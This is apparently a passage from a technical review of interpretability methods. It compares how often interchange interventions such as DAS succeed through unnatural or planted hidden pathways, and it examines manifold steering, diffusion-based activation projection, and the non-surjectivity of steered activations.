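In unmodified models, Liu and Chen measured the share of successful interventions with a range-clamping HPC above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. They also tested three of the four models on indirect-object identification. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen.

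Restricted DAS gave a more varied picture. Excluding fewer high-variance directions made it succeed more often:

| Model | Task | High-variance directions excluded | Successes | HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 1 | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 1 | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Indirect object | 1 | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 1 | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 4 | 155 | 47 (30%) |
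| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 32 | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 1 | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Indirect object | 1 | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with one direction excluded had an HPC above 1. This fits the explanation that the genuine signal spans more directions than the researchers removed.

In Qwen, about 30% of the agreement successes exceeded 1 when restricted DAS excluded one or four directions. Liu and Chen describe these only as candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. All came from patches at the last token after layer 20 and involved naturally active neurons whose values were outside their usual ranges. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of all agreement examples, so the candidates make up about 2% of its attempts.

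A less worrying explanation is that these interventions may have activated the model's ordinary mechanism more strongly than natural inputs do. They produced larger margins than whole-activation patches at the same place, and their activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural ones by local-PCA distance. Clamping could then remove more than a natural margin and still leave enough to give the same answer, as in the made-up example with a push of 4. Checking whether the answer changes under clamping would help test this explanation, although later layers may compensate for clamped neurons or be disrupted by them. The ranges also come from the benchmark's templates, so a value outside those ranges might be ordinary in other text.

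### How common are natural hidden pathways?

Planted pathways can test whether a detector works when a pathway exists, but not how often training creates one, because Liu and Chen chose how many to plant, how strong to make them, and when they would activate. The 81% to 100% figure for DAS therefore applies to models with 24 planted units, and is weak evidence of how often published DAS results are misleading.

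Evidence about how often hidden pathways occur naturally has to come from the unmodified models, and its value depends on what the check can detect. In the modified models, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three more visible families. If natural pathways were equally visible, the 0.8% flagged for standard interventions would correspond to a true share of at most about 1%. But the same threshold flagged at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes for in-range pathways, and in Pythia-6.9B it flagged 0.3% on the gender task and none on agreement. Even if all 2,232 restricted-DAS successes in that model depended on in-range combinations, the check would probably flag almost none of them.

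Where the intervention is made also matters. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised running DAS. Their low rates are consistent with that advice. But because they didn't test how common misleading directions are inside feed-forward blocks, their results don't settle the dispute between the Makelov and Wu groups.

HPC also misses pathways that run through attention, because it clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found signs of such pathways in six small unmodified models. It compared DAS with patching the whole activation, which involves no learning and so cannot create a pathway. At 4,300 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested, DAS moved the answer in the intended direction, but patching the whole activation had no significant effect in that direction. This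 remained true when the whole-activation patch could include one other region of the same layer.

The median of these effects was 4% of the change caused by replacing the entire input, and nine in ten were below 43%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns at their values from the recipient's run, 75% of the total effect disappeared.

A learned direction can work by changing attention, even at a position where swapping the whole activation has little effect. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Swapping the whole activation at the verb ("cherished") after layer 10 between positive and negative reviews produced 9% of the effect of swapping the entire input. Swapping only along the DAS direction produced 86%, which fell to 9% when attention was held fixed. The DAS swap made heads at the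 last token attend more to the verb, so the altered information there had far more influence than usual.

Tanyel and Ayvaz say that effects at places where whole-activation patching does nothing look like pernicious divergence from the outside. They leave open whether to call these effects illusions or, as Wu and colleagues would, evidence of latent causal structure. Their results are compatible with the low rates from Liu and Chen because the two studies count different things. Tanyel and Ayvaz count any measurable effect, mostly through attention. Liu and Chen count only cases where the intervention successfully changes the answer and feed-forward neurons leave their natural ranges.

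## Fitting the natural activations and intervening along the fit

Two methods from 2026 fit a model to the network's natural activations and then take the intervention value from the fit, whereas researchers apply distance scores and clamps to a value they have already chosen. Manifold steering fits a curve to the activations for a single concept, such as the days of the week. Activation diffusion learns the distribution of all the activations at one layer.

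### A curve through the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted the curve to its activations at layer 28 of 32:

1. Keep only the 64 directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
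3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, through the points in calendar order, and join its ends.

Months also get a closed curve, while letters and ages get an open one.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations for two days, $u_0$ and $u_1$ their positions along the curve, and $s(u)$ the point at position $u$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, ordinary steering and manifold steering write in

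$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Along the curve, Llama's output probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

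To score this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, $\mathcal M_y$, through the model's average *outputs* on unaltered prompts. Each output is a set of probabilities for the days, plus one for everything else. The naturalness score, or energy, adds up how far the steered outputs $p(t)$ stray from that curve:

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q\in\mathcal M_y}\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt$$

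A lower score means a more natural result. A reverse version of the test started from a path along the natural outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that produce it. It then measured how closely those activations follow the fitted activation curve, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, curve | $R^2$, straight line | $R^2$, optimised path |
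|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curve lowers the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average, and the optimised paths lie closer to it than straight lines do. However, the reverse test would have missed a route through a dormant direction elsewhere in the activation, because the optimiser could use only 32 directions and the comparison counts only directions in which the curve itself extends.

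### The same endpoint by a different route

An interchange intervention needs only the final value, "Thursday", and both paths end at the same average activation. The paths therefore differ in energy only at the intermediate values, which most hypothesis tests never use.

The comparison also favours the curve, which is built to pass through every day's average, while the straight line passes through only two. Straight segments joining neighbouring days would be a stronger baseline. In the circle example, the midpoint of such a segment is only 10% of the radius inside the circle, compared with 78% for the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday. Much of the benefit may come from passing through the days in between, and little from the curve's exact shape.

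The shape matters more when a researcher wants to apply the same shift everywhere. On the circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's position gives a point 1.76 radii from the centre, in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday. Moving one step along the curve from Thursday gives Friday, as intended. A mean-difference vector computed for one pair of days can therefore fail for another, even if the model represents the days well.

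A second experiment is closer to what a hypothesis test requires, because it changes one variable while holding another fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama words generated by a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid and fitted a two-dimensional surface to its activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the predicted position on the grid in that direction and had little effect on the other coordinate.

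They also steered a small video model that predicts frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, but frames decoded partway along a straight line showed it blurred or in an ambiguous place. Distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances correlate at 0.06, because the activation curve folds back and brings points that are far apart along it close together.

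A more basic limit is that the energy depends only on outputs. If an intervention produces an ordinary answer through a hidden pathway, its energy is low. For example, the suspicious carry variable that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama changed 91 to 81, which is a natural output for the model.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that positions on curves fitted to natural activations could serve as the units of causal analysis, and that the fit helps rule out the degenerate alignments a very flexible map allows. The fit does narrow the choice of alignments, but natural values alone don't rule out the degenerate ones. In the earlier two-bit example, every patched activation was natural and the hypothesis was still false.

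### A surface learned without labels

Fitting the spline requires the right answer to every question and the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder instead, so the researcher has to supply the list of possible answer words, but not their order or which one is right for each prompt. The encoder compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers into one number per possible answer, or seven numbers for the days of the week. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the compressed activations for two prompts matches the distance between the model's output distributions for those prompts.

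An intervention then follows the shortest path between two activations, where the length of a path with points $\pi_k$ and steps $\Delta_k$ is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_k\sqrt{\lVert J(\pi_k)\,\Delta_k\rVert^2+\epsilon\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}$$

$J$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives. The first term penalizes movement that changes the code, and the second adds a small penalty for any movement.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, labelled curve | Energy, learned surface |
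|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The learned surface does best on weekdays and months and worst on letters and ages. But its paths overwrite all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while the straight line and the labelled curve overwrite 64 directions and keep the rest of the recipient's activation. On weekdays, those two methods barely steered the model. A weekday was the top prediction at only 4% to 5% of the points along their paths, and they reached the intended day 29% of the time, compared with 76% for the learned surface. Energy can also be low because the output hardly changed, which is how Oozeer and colleagues explain the better scores of the straight line and the labelled curve on letters and ages.

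More surprisingly, the labelled curve has almost no advantage over the straight line here, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found a nearly threefold one on weekdays. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the same model and got lower energies throughout, so the two sets of energies aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the size of the original advantage as settled.

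The learned surface also isn't quite a model of where natural activations lie. Its encoder learns which differences between activations change the output, so a path can drift in every other direction with almost no penalty. Oozeer and colleagues did train encoders on distances between the activations themselves, but steering with them failed. The missing output information may not be the reason, because those encoders were limited to the 64 directions, where encoders trained on outputs failed as well.

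### Projecting an edit with a diffusion model

A curve for weekdays doesn't help test a hypothesis about another feature. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) model a whole layer instead. They ran Llama models on web text and collected one billion unlabeled residual-stream activations from the middle layer. They then trained a separate network to remove noise from activations; the one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters.

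Each training example mixes a real activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Small steps in the opposite direction turn noise into something resembling a natural activation. To use this on an edited activation, the researcher doesn't start from pure noise:

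1. Add the steering vector to the recipient's activation, and rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Mix the result with noise. Luo and colleagues use $t = 0.5$, so half of each.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and write the result into the model.

The added noise hides fine detail, which the denoiser fills in from what it has learned about natural activations. With more noise, the denoiser can make a larger correction, but less of the edit remains.

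Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and on three personality traits. A language model rated how fluent each text was and how strongly it expressed the intended concept. Projection raised the concept score at the same level of fluency, so it doesn't just weaken the edit. Weakening the edit, as with a smaller steering vector, would make the text more fluent but less on-topic, without improving the trade-off between the two. The gains were largest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, which makes the edit big enough to do a lot of damage.

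The fit is good but not exact. The Fréchet distance between generated and real activations is 5.93 for the larger Llama, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. Passing unedited activations through the procedure raised the model's next-token loss by 0.05, a quarter of the increase from a comparable sparse autoencoder. Since the projection itself has an effect, the fair baseline for a projected edit is the recipient's own activation after the same projection.

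The diffusion model also treats each token's activation separately, so an activation that belongs to "Louvre" counts as equally natural in a prompt about the Colosseum. The model can therefore repair joint unnaturalness but has no information about conditional unnaturalness.

### How much of the edit survives

A simple case shows what projection removes. Suppose that natural values along some direction follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ after the rescaling, independently of other directions, and that the denoiser is perfect. Mixing in noise shrinks the edit to a fraction $1-t$ of its size. Denoising then rescales everything so that natural activations regain their usual spread. The share of the edit that survives, on average, is

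$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}}$$

| Natural spread along the edited direction | $t=0.2$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=3$ | 99.7% | 95% | 60% |
| $s=1$ | 97% | 71% | 24% |
| $s=0.1$ | 37% | 10% | 2.5% |

Real activations aren't normally distributed, but the same pattern should roughly hold, with projection preserving edits along directions that vary a lot and erasing those along directions that hardly vary. Researchers want edits along dormant directions to be erased. In the copying network, a perfect projection would return the patched middle value from 2 to 0 and deactivate the dormant pathway.

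However, the same filter also removes deliberate departures from a correlation. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either −1 or 1 and are always equal on natural inputs. A researcher starts from (−1, −1) and sets A to 1 to see which feature the output follows. The resulting combination, (1, −1), never occurs naturally and is equally far from the two natural states. A perfect denoiser therefore returns (−1, −1) half the time, which undoes the edit, and (1, 1) the other half, which changes B as well. Either way, A and B are equal again, so the hypothesis that the network uses A and the hypothesis that it uses B predict the same output.

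If the researcher sees only that the projected edit changed the output half the time, the experiment looks like a moderately successful test of A. The researcher can catch the problem by measuring A and B again after the projection, for example with probes. If A no longer has its intended value, or B has changed, the experiment didn't test the hypothesis. Fluency scores can't reveal this, because both natural states lead to fluent text.

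Less noise preserves more of the edit, but also more of whatever made it unnatural. When the edit itself is the unnatural part, no value of $t$ can preserve the edit and remove what is unnatural. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure loses information, and suggest giving the denoiser the clean activation as well. This could help it restore details of the recipient that the edit wasn't meant to change, but it wouldn't create natural examples of a combination that has none.

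### No prompt produces the edited state

Even a perfect projection doesn't return an activation that the network could have reached by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that with probability 1, a steered activation matches no prompt's activation.

There are only countably many prompts, so natural activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space. For any two prompts, let $g(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between the natural activation of one and the steered activation of the other, as a function of the network's weights $\Theta$. If the network uses only real-analytic functions, a class of smooth functions, then $g$ is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ isn't zero, so the two activations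 match with probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

The proof assumes that:

- the feed-forward blocks use a real-analytic function such as GELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU;
- the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, followed by a finite number of training steps;
- the steering adds one vector at every token position, and this vector is either random or a difference of means over at least two prompts per group;
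- the network computes with exact real numbers.

A specially chosen vector can force a match at one position, but the match then almost surely fails at the next.

Patching a whole activation from a donor isn't steering in this sense, because the inserted vector occurs in the donor's run. But the proof builds on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely give different activations. So only the donor prompt produces the donor's activation, and no prompt produces it together with the recipient's earlier activations.

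Mishra and colleagues' proof assumes exact numbers, and they say that it doesn't cover rounding. It couldn't hold unchanged if activations were rounded. An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation. This doesn't mean that any particular steered activation has a matching prompt.

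Mishra and colleagues also searched for matches in three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from its natural activations but failed at the first token when given steered ones. That failure is weak evidence about long prompts, because the first position has only one candidate activation per token. The closest candidate was usually the original token, even under strong steering. This is more informative, because it shows that steering had displaced the state without moving it towards that of another prompt.

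### Near or probable

The theorem doesn't establish how far the altered activation is from the nearest one a prompt can produce. Suppose that prompts could produce only whole numbers. Adding a random decimal to one would almost surely give a number that no prompt produces, but the result could be 3.0000001 or 3.5. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance to later work.

"On-manifold" therefore has to mean that a state is near natural activations or probable under a model of them, not that some prompt can reach it. The weekday curve has uncountably many points, so prompts can reach almost none of them, and a diffusion model's random output is almost surely a state that no prompt can reach. Both methods would fail a reachability standard even if they worked perfectly.

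Calling a state "near" requires a measure of distance and a scale. One sensible scale is the distance between activations for paraphrases of the same prompt, since those should count as equivalent. Even then, distance at the intervention site detected planted pathways poorly, so a near state can still trigger unusual computation later in the network.

Judging how probable an activation is requires a fitted distribution, and the most probable activation can be unlike any natural one. In a normal distribution with 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 64 away from it. An activation equal to the mean therefore has a far higher density than any activation the network actually produces. It is better to require that the state be about as probable as a typical natural activation than to make it as probable as possible. The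 same caution applies to the averages that anchor the weekday curve and to the averaged targets of the counterfactual latent loss.

### Training the network on the altered states

A researcher can also change the network instead of the intervention. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs want every intervention to come from a *training-supported intervention family*, meaning that training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them.

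Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so masking a token to measure its influence gives the model a kind of input it has seen throughout training.

Edits to internal concepts have weaker support. Steerling passes its final hidden state through a layer of concepts, most usefully ones with human labels, before computing the output. The logit for token $y$ is a sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder:

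$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Madsen and colleagues count an edit as supported if it stays within the range of values observed for that concept or uses a sampled value. This criterion guarantees only marginal naturalness, and the in-range pathways in the planted benchmark showed how combinations of ordinary values can mislead. The risk is smaller in Steerling because only a linear step follows the concepts. Changing one concept's contribution by 2 changes the logit by 2, whatever values the other concepts have, so an unusual combination can't activate a later unit in that forward pass. The guarantee doesn't cover how the earlier layers computed the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say that it isn't a claim about every neuron or attention head.

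This requires a new model and a lot of labelling. Guide Labs annotated more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. The company reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The tradeoff may be acceptable to someone who is about to train a model anyway.

Someone who wants to explain an existing model faces a different problem, because the explanation would be of another network. Further training on altered states doesn't avoid this, because it can change what is being studied. In the digit task, mismatching 1% of the training digits was enough to shift the network from relying on ink to relying mostly on size. A researcher who added small red digits to the training data to make the test familiar would find that the network uses size, but this would be true only of the retrained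 network.

Training a network on altered states can even hide a mechanism. In the dropout example, zero ablation produced states the model had been trained on, so it switched the model to its backup and made an important module look irrelevant. Training on altered states makes the network's response to them meaningful, but the network may respond that way only to those states.

### Good steering and correct explanations

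A steering method succeeds if the text has the intended property and remains fluent, however the network produces it. An explanation makes a claim about how the network produces the text, so the same success may be very weak evidence for it. Letting an optimiser learn from the outputs, as the label-free encoder did, also improves steering but weakens a test, because the outputs are then no longer surprising.

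Wurgaft and colleagues' results support the claim that, near the end of its computation, Llama represents the days of the week on a loop. Activations for neighbouring days lie next to each other, and moving around the loop moves the answer through the week. The results don't show how the model adds four days to Monday. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so the loop may represent an answer that the model has already computed.

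Suppose the hypothesis is that an earlier layer stores the starting day as a position on a loop, and that later layers rotate it by the number of days. In "four days after Monday", moving the stored day to Wednesday should change the answer from Friday to Sunday. But a model that looks up memorised answers for each day and number would also pass this test. Moving the stored day halfway between Monday and Tuesday would better distinguish rotation from lookup, because rotation should give an answer divided between Friday and Saturday, while the lookup hypothesis implies no particular answer.

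No question about whole days produces that halfway value, so a fitted curve would give the researcher a value that donors can't. A clean split between Friday and Saturday, repeated for other days and numbers, would be good evidence for rotation. An erratic answer would be ambiguous, since the network might rotate real days correctly and still mishandle a day that doesn't exist. Wurgaft and colleagues changed only variables that the model outputs directly, and left controlling intermediate variables to future work.
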